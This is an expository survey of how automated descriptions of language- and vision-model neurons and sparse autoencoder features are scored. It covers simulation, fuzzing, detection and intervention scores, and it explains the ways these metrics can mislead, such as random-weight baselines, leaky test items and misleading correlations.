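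The researchers compared the automatic descriptions with ones a human expert wrote for 100 random neurons. The expert could see the scores and revise each description, and wrote about three versions per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, with the automatic ones scoring higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. Because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, it might have been biased towards them, so the researchers repeated the test with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

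The rise from 0.15 to 0.61 since 2023 doesn't measure the improvement in explanations, because the subject model, the text and the simulator were all different, and the test for each neuron used 20 strong excerpts and only five random ones. The comparison with the expert is more informative because both sets of descriptions were tested the same way. The automatic method scored higher than one skilled person, but the expert's descriptions may still have been easier to understand, and Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between words and activations that make no sense to people.

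Asking the explainer to reason step by step and giving it more than one solved example are popular techniques, but both lowered the descriptions' scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the explainer's attempts too similar, which left less to gain from choosing the best one.

### Explaining SAE features

The procedure also works for SAE features, since it needs only one number per token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used GPT-4 to write the explanations but GPT-3.5 to simulate them, because OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities to outside users. It tested each feature on five strong and five random excerpts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same procedure but skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 excerpts, so its average score leaves out the rarest features.

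*Jumping Ahead* (2024) used Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator, and scored 1,000 features from each SAE. It also scored an untrained SAE with random weights. The random features scored much worse than the trained ones but clearly above zero, so scores should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero. The simulator predicted activations on the same excerpts that the explainer had seen. This makes the scores less reliable, because a description that lists the words in those excerpts could score well even if it didn't apply to any others.

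Averaging over features can also misrepresent an SAE as a whole. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In a typical one, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were harder to interpret than the rest. A simple average gives each of them the same weight as a feature that almost never fires, so it can overstate how much of the SAE's activity the explanations cover.

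Simulation is expensive for dictionaries of this size, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced cheaper scores.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

An explanation based on activating text describes only the inputs that activate a unit. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make the model more likely to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The neuron would receive the same explanation and correlation score in either case.

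A neuron's weights provide some of the missing information. In the car network, the signs of the output weights show that A raises the car score and B lowers it. For GPT-2 XL, OpenAI published a list of the tokens that each neuron most directly promotes or suppresses. OpenAI calculated a neuron's effect on a token by multiplying each number in the neuron's output vector by a scaling factor from the model's final normalisation step, then taking the dot product with the token's embedding. This calculation requires no text, but it leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers.

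Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model write explanations from lists of this kind. They also tried lists of the tokens whose probability rises most when the feature is amplified during a run. Both types of explanation predicted a feature's effect on the output better than explanations based on activating text did. Combining information about inputs and outputs gave the best results on tests of both.

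### Several meanings, and more exact language

A single short description can't accurately cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take the excerpts that activate a unit, group them by similarity, and describe each group separately. For the unit that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles, this should give two precise descriptions instead of a vague one such as "proper names".

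*NeuronScope* (2026) first breaks the explanation into simple conditions that a test could prove wrong, then groups similar conditions into separate meanings. For one neuron, the groups might be words for causes and uses of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it produced about five meanings per neuron, with an average score of 0.453 before a final step that refines them. Extra descriptions can raise the score just by giving the simulator more information, so showing that a neuron has five meanings requires each one to predict activations that the others miss.

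Ordinary language can also be too vague to test. Atkinson and Feucht point out that many of the highest-scoring explanations from 2023 were extremely vague, so what they cover depends on how the simulator interprets them. The phrase "words related to correctness" might or might not include "wrong". One proposed remedy is to write explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, whose expressions have fixed meanings. If people need training to interpret a restricted form of English correctly, the argument goes, they might as well learn a language that is already precise.

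*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured language that falls between the two. It has separate elements for an exact string, the forms of a word, and a range of related meanings, as well as ways to combine them and specify a context. An explanation can distinguish a feature that fires on the exact word "run" from one that also fires on "ran", or on anything to do with running. The structured explanations were about as accurate as ordinary prose, but shorter and more consistent. Two features that do the same thing are therefore more likely to receive the same explanation, which makes them easier to find.

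## Other ways to score an explanation

Simulation is expensive because the simulator must predict an activation for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that testing a feature on 100 short texts takes about 497,000 input tokens if the simulator predicts activations one at a time. With Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, this costs $18,700 per 100,000 features, or about $3 million for the 16 million features of the GPT-4 dictionary. OpenAI's method of predicting all of an excerpt's activations in one run cuts the cost to about a fifth, but it needs probabilities that the best commercial models don't provide.

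Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argued that scoring explanations of SAE features doesn't require this much detail. Such a feature is inactive on almost all text, so whether it fires at all matters most. They therefore had a language model (the judge) use each description to classify texts by whether they activate the feature.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge gets the description and five short texts, then outputs 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the others. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge outputs 1 for a text if every marked token fits the description. The marked tokens are activating tokens in some texts and non-activating tokens in the rest.

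The researchers usually tested a description on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and on 100 that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The median description scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while the median for random descriptions was 0.51 on both.

Fuzzing and detection can give the same description very different scores. One feature fires on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because", and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to further information in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that the marked words were verbs of this kind. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it was too vague about which texts contain the feature.

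Fuzzing doesn't test whether the judge could have found the right tokens without the marks. The description "URLs containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to predict which parts of each URL activated the feature. The marks can also reveal the answer. Chen found simple rules that do well on some fuzzing tests without using the description.

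Both scores depend on which inactive texts the judge receives. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only when the word refers to finance. The overly broad description "the word bank" would still score well, because a random inactive text is unlikely to mention a river bank. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues suggest choosing inactive texts that activate similar features, which would make the test harder.

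Scoring that takes less compute lets researchers test descriptions on weak activations as well as strong ones. For one feature, the explainer was given only the strongest examples and produced a description about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it was given examples from the whole distribution, the description also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. But a wider sample can make a pattern harder to find. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a description that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

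### Embedding similarity, costs and agreement

Embedding scoring replaces the judge with a small model that turns texts into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares the description's vector with each text's vector. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text is more similar to the description than a randomly chosen inactive one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

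The embedding score works poorly for features that depend on one word. A feature that fires on "plus" and similar connecting words scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. By contrast, a feature described as words for movement and progression scored 0.74 on embedding, because the activating texts did mention motion, but only 0.04 on simulation, because the simulator predicted activations on the wrong words.

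The table compares the scores. The costs are for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge or simulator for every score except embedding. The last two columns show rank correlations with simulation scores, over 800 descriptions, and with people's scores, over 81 descriptions.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
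|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 104,900–496,900 | $3,600–18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both mainly test which tokens are active. It also agrees best with human ratings, and it costs less than a fifth as much as the cheaper form of simulation. The human raters judged how well a description fitted a text, on a scale from "not related" to "describes the activation of the tokens". Because the top rating refers to individual tokens, the scale may have favoured fuzzing over detection. The researchers recommend using more than one score, since a disagreement between scores can show what is wrong with a description.

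### Intervention scoring

All these scores test whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Intervention scoring instead tests whether it predicts what the feature does to the model's output. The researchers have the subject model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once while they change the feature's activation. The judge reads each continuation, and the score is

S = average log P(description | changed text) − average log P(description | normal text)

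where P is the probability that the judge gives to the description after reading the text. If the description's probability is typically 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 100 after changed text, S is ln 10, or about 2.3.

A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same words every time, which is easy to describe but reveals little about its normal behaviour. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

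In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. A researcher who used detection alone might have dismissed it as uninterpretable.

### Testing on generated text and images

Another approach is to generate new inputs from the description and check whether they activate the unit. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, SASC (Summarize and Score). It collects the three-word phrases that activate a unit most strongly and has a language model write five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, the language model writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't. The score is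 the difference between the unit's average responses to the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary text. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

SASC recovered the right description for 88% of 54 artificial units, each built to respond to a known topic such as sport. Its success rate fell to 75% without the scoring step, and to 67% when the phrases came from an unrelated collection of texts.

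In a comparison on BERT, an early language model, SASC's descriptions also scored higher than human-written ones for 61% of the features. This comparison favours SASC because it had used the same score to choose its descriptions.

Text generated from an explanation can reveal errors that are hard to see in examples. In one case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a public database described a feature as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from this description did not activate the feature at all, while texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another feature's description mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to "Hates" in film titles.

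For image networks, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses the description as a prompt for an image generator. It then compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

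*CoSy* tested both scores on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the names of the classes. In ResNet18, correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random names had 0.47 and −0.11. However, class names such as "coffee mug" are easy to draw. The image generator may draw textures or abstract patterns badly, so a low score for such a description could come from bad images even if the description is right. *LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy as a benchmark for new description methods.

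A more basic weakness of scores on generated inputs is that they don't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets and the description is "dogs", every generated picture of a dog will activate the neuron. The description will score as well as the correct one because the test includes no other pets.

### Separating bad descriptions from bad features

A low score may mean that the description is wrong or that the feature has no simple meaning. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to help tell these problems apart.

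- Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. It is |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.
- Responsiveness uses the same formula on real texts, after a judge has rated how clearly each one fits the description.
- Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations all fit the description.
- Faithfulness measures how much changing the feature's activation can increase the share of the model's outputs that fit the description.

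Purity is the average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the texts by activation, finds the share of texts so far that fit the description at each text that fits, and averages these shares. If the first and third of three texts fit, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the purity is 0.83. Faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of outputs that fit when the feature is off and R is the highest share that any change to the feature produces. Faithfulness is 0.5 if the share rises from 10% to 55%, and 0 if no change raises it.

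One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated the feature contained the word. Clarity was low because texts written about belts did not activate it. The feature is easy to understand, and only its description needs fixing. Another feature's description captured its main meaning, but purity was low because the feature also responded to other things. A longer description that covers all its meanings could raise the score, so low purity doesn't always mean that a feature is uninterpretable.

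Puri and colleagues also tested Transluce's published descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity. Choosing descriptions by simulation score alone therefore did not find the neurons with one clear meaning.

These scores still depend on a judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not fitting a description and 79% of those it rated as clearly fitting, but on only 45% of those it rated as partly fitting. FADE reduces this problem by discarding texts that the judge rates as partly fitting.

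### Scores that need no description

Researchers can also test whether a unit has a recognisable pattern without putting the pattern into words. In one test, a person sees examples of images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then decides which of two new images activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses from experiments on image networks. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret. Units that fire more rarely were not easier to interpret either, which is evidence against using sparsity as a substitute for interpretability.

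They released the responses so that others could develop automatic measures. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's Machine Interpretability Score (2024) replaces the person with a model of visual similarity, which compares the two new images with the examples. The score estimates how likely this model is to choose correctly. Researchers can use it to compare far more units than people could test, but it doesn't reveal what any unit responds to.

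Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed a similar test for text, called intruder detection. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't, the intruder. The test marks the activating tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so the test can measure weak activations separately from strong ones.

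The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84 but were usually lower, which suggests the model was not relying on patterns people can't see.

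Human intruder scores correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50. The gap may be partly because detection doesn't mark tokens. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needed less compute, using a small embedding model in a way similar to the Machine Interpretability Score. Its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, probably because the embeddings didn't capture what the marks meant.

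In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different part of the activation distribution. If most features had one meaning and were simply on or off, nobody should be able to find such an intruder. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Activation strength therefore often carries information, but it doesn't match a simple scale from less to more.

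### Detection as a standard number

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a form of detection part of *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each feature from text with marked tokens, then predicts which new texts activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

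M is the number of texts, yₘ is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 otherwise, and ŷₘ is the prediction. The term in brackets is 1 when yₘ and ŷₘ match. The same paper calls this "average precision", but the formula is ordinary accuracy.

A standard score makes it easier to compare work by different teams. *CE-Bench* (2025), for example, checks a new measure against the SAEBench scores of 48 SAEs. But Zhang and Wang report that the score rarely shows a statistically significant difference between SAE designs, which is the main thing people want to compare with it. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in such scores.

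Other standard interpretability measures may not agree with the automated score either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used captions to adapt the score to SAEs for image networks, and a user study supported the result. The usual interpretability metrics for these SAEs did not correlate with the adapted score or with one another.

### Why rare features need a different metric

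Suppose a description correctly flags 90% of the texts that activate a feature and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts, is (90% + 95%)/2 = 92.5%. A detection test with 100 texts of each kind would also give an accuracy of 92.5%, and about 95% of the flagged texts would activate the feature.

But if the feature is active on only 1 text in 1,000, then 100,000 ordinary texts include 100 active ones and 99,900 inactive ones. The description flags 90 of the active texts and 4,995 of the inactive ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged texts, or 1.8%, activate the feature, although the description's balanced accuracy is still 92.5%.

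In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show which scores have this problem. They represent almost every existing test as two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other records whether the description fits each input. The metric is the formula that compares the two lists. The second list can come from people, a judge or the prompts that generated the inputs, so very different tests may share a metric and its weaknesses.

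Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description, so "animal" gets a perfect 1 despite being too broad. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, and it is 1 for "dog", which is too narrow. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet".

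Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels that say the description fits, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds more of these labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric should fall in both tests. The table shows how far each metric falls from a starting score of 1, given a perfect description of a feature that is active on 1 text in 1,000.

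| Metric | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Accuracy hardly changes in either case because it depends mostly on the 999 inactive texts. Balanced accuracy hardly changes for the broad description because it wrongly flags only one of those 999 texts.

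The researchers ran both checks on real units from image and language models, and on ideal units with different activation rates. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. Of the 18 metrics, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve passed. Balanced accuracy fell for just 54% of real units when the description became too broad. CoSy's two metrics have the opposite bias, as its AUC fell for only 53% of units and its MAD for 60% when the description became too narrow.

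A good formula also needs a representative sample. Correlation detected broad descriptions for 99.9% of real units on random inputs, but for only 60% on the mixture of strongest and random inputs that OpenAI used for simulation. The F1 score in the example above also depends on the sample. It is 0.92 on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but 0.03 when the feature is active at its natural rate.

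Passing the checks is necessary but doesn't prove that a metric is good, so the researchers also tested how well each metric separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones. They used units with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, recall 0.67 and correlation on the mixed sample 0.66.

Judging a representative sample takes a lot of work when a feature is rare, because finding 100 active texts may mean reading 100,000. A researcher can instead measure the error rates on active and inactive texts separately, then calculate precision using how often the feature is naturally active. But this requires many inactive texts. If a description wrongly flags none of 100 inactive texts, its true error rate on such texts could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 97% of the texts it flags would be false alarms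 for a feature active on 1 text in 1,000.

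## How good scores can mislead

Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics by making a correct description less accurate and checking whether its score fell. Other researchers started with neurons and features that already looked interpretable and searched for mistakes. They found that the mistakes had causes ranging from the choice of text to the assumption that a feature's activations reveal its effect.

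### One neuron with several apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not a hidden unit of an MLP.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly all asked about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone with only one of these sources would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but the description would have been wrong for the others.

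Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets. A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning.

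Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the arrangement of BERT's vectors. Sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of the space, so a simple classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one small neighbourhood, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no general meaning.

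Some directions have a meaning only within one source of text. The researchers checked pairs of neurons and words. In the novels, 27% of the pairs had a steady trend, meaning that the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% had a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect some neurons. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token. These neurons should do the same thing in any context. The paper takes its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many datasets, and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of those datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

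### Errors in the highest-scoring descriptions

About 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI studied in 2023 had descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a stricter test to a random 300 of these neurons, treating each description as a claim that the neuron fires on every string that fits the description and on no others.

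To find strings that should activate a neuron but don't, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each in a sentence. To find the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for strings that did activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description.

The average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the strings that fitted a description failed to activate the neuron. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and on a sentence about Philadelphia that named no day, but it didn't fire on "Thursday".

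The simulation score can miss such errors because it uses so few excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts will all contain "2000", so the error will lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one in 1,000 excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%, and the description will almost always get a near-perfect score.

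The stricter test may overstate the errors somewhat, because it counts any activation above zero as firing. The correlation depends mostly on strong activations, so some of the mistakes may involve activations too weak to matter. Even so, a description that is wrong about a word like "Thursday" is an unreliable guide for editing the model.

The paper's second test uses patching to check whether the model relies on the neuron for the concept in its description. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, one can run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

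The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They therefore patched groups of neurons, using tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, and chose each group by one of three methods:

- at random
- by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept
- by whether the neurons fired on words for the concept and not on other words in the test inputs.

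Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better on numbers, but still far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the best 20% of the neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

Part of the problem is that single neurons are too small a unit, since even the better method needed hundreds of them. But that method also found useful neurons that the descriptions missed, although it had the advantage of using the test inputs to choose neurons.

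### Networks with random weights

An untrained network should have no learned features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this to check SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained embeddings.

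The experiment also included a control with no stable structure, which used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

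Random networks can score well because they still respond to the same word in roughly the same way each time. In one such network, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A feature like this is easy to predict, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned. The explainer still described it as firing on nouns for people or things with authority over something.

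Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 bits if it fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Some features of the largest trained model had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. In the random versions, the score tended to fall as entropy rose.

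These results show that a high average score is not evidence of learning. They don't show that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim this. The result may depend on the kind of data. An earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that words and their meanings are.

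Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature fires. In the mildest version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

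The mildest version came close to a normal SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, its features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE, and it was at least as good at changing one fact about a city without changing others. The stricter versions did worse. With fixed directions, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With fixed firing weights, only about 30% of the features had detection scores above 0.7.

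The close match is less surprising than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, so the mildest version had a lot of room to learn. Still, the experiment shows that two quite different dictionaries can get almost the same scores. Korznikov and colleagues call it a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves.

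They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

### Test items that reveal the answer

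Chen scored well on fuzzing tests without the description by using simple rules that exploit how software builds the test items. One set of items came from 17-token texts stored for GPT-2 small features in Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. In 91% of the texts that activated a feature, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cropped the text around that token.

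One rule is to answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, which requires neither the description nor the text. Another is to count the marks, since inactive texts had 3.6 on average and active texts had 1.9. The table compares the balanced accuracy of such rules with that of the language models that judged the same items. The delphi software is the open-source version of the fuzzing and detection tests by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues.

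| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current delphi software | One fixed token not marked | 0.978 | – |

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks in inactive texts were in random positions instead, the middle-token rule would still score 0.880. The current delphi software also has a separate leak, in that the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 active texts in each feature's test.

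The language models showed little sign of using these clues. On the stored items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake, but there were only 16 such items per judge. The evidence on whether the models counted marks is unclear.

A simulator trained on such texts is more likely to learn the clues. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict activations from descriptions, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438. The first model's score fell to 0.193 on texts that Chen cropped at random positions.

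These randomly cropped texts also show how much of an ordinary simulation score remains when position doesn't help predict activations. Over 49 features, Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on the new texts, about 69% as much. With shuffled descriptions it scored only 0.013. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 on the new texts with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models were using the descriptions. The cropping may not explain all of the drop in Jev's score, because the new texts were also longer and included more inactive examples.

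Jev ranked the features similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. So the published scores may be too high but still put the features in the right order, although a test of one model on 49 features could easily miss a partial reordering. Nobody yet knows how much of the fuzzing score would remain without the clues. Chen worked out how to remove them, by giving inactive texts the same pattern of marks as active ones, but did not build such a test.

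### Features that are active but have little effect

Researchers often look for SAE features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then change those features to control it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why this can fail. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to predict the output from the first neuron's activation will have a slope of 1, which suggests that changing that neuron would change the output by the same amount, when it would actually have no effect. More examples can't correct this mistake if the two neurons' activations never differ.

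The same problem occurs on a larger scale in language models, where a feature's activations can correlate with the probability of the right answer even if the feature barely affects it. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B put a probability of 0.349 on "Turkish". A statistical method ranked the features by how strongly their activations correlated with the probability of the right answer. Removing the top-ranked feature had almost no effect, while removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

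The alternative is to estimate a feature's effect from the gradient, as attribution patching does, and average the estimate over prompts.

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on four language models and up to eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic. For the features that the statistical method selected, the gradient estimate was typically 3–5% as large as the fitted slope. When they removed single features, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the fitted slope.

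The second range is far below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because many predictions were exactly zero. The fitted line used only activations at the last token, where many features never fired. The researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, which puts the line at a disadvantage in the comparison. The gradient closely matched the effects of small changes, but for most features it was far off when the change was five times the feature's highest observed activation.

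### When ablation finds the wrong features

Interventions can also mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE features by how much the language model's error rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point and the order of the training data. Of 50 features chosen at random, only about 27 would have had no match. One would expect the opposite, since features the model depends on should be easier to find again.

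The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE may reconstruct this component from several features that each point partly along it.

Suppose the activation is (10, 0). An SAE could rebuild it as (5, 5) + (5, −5), using two features whose second components cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (5, −5), which has an error of −5 along the second axis, where the original was 0. The feature looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation. Another SAE could split the same activation differently, so its most important features would be different.

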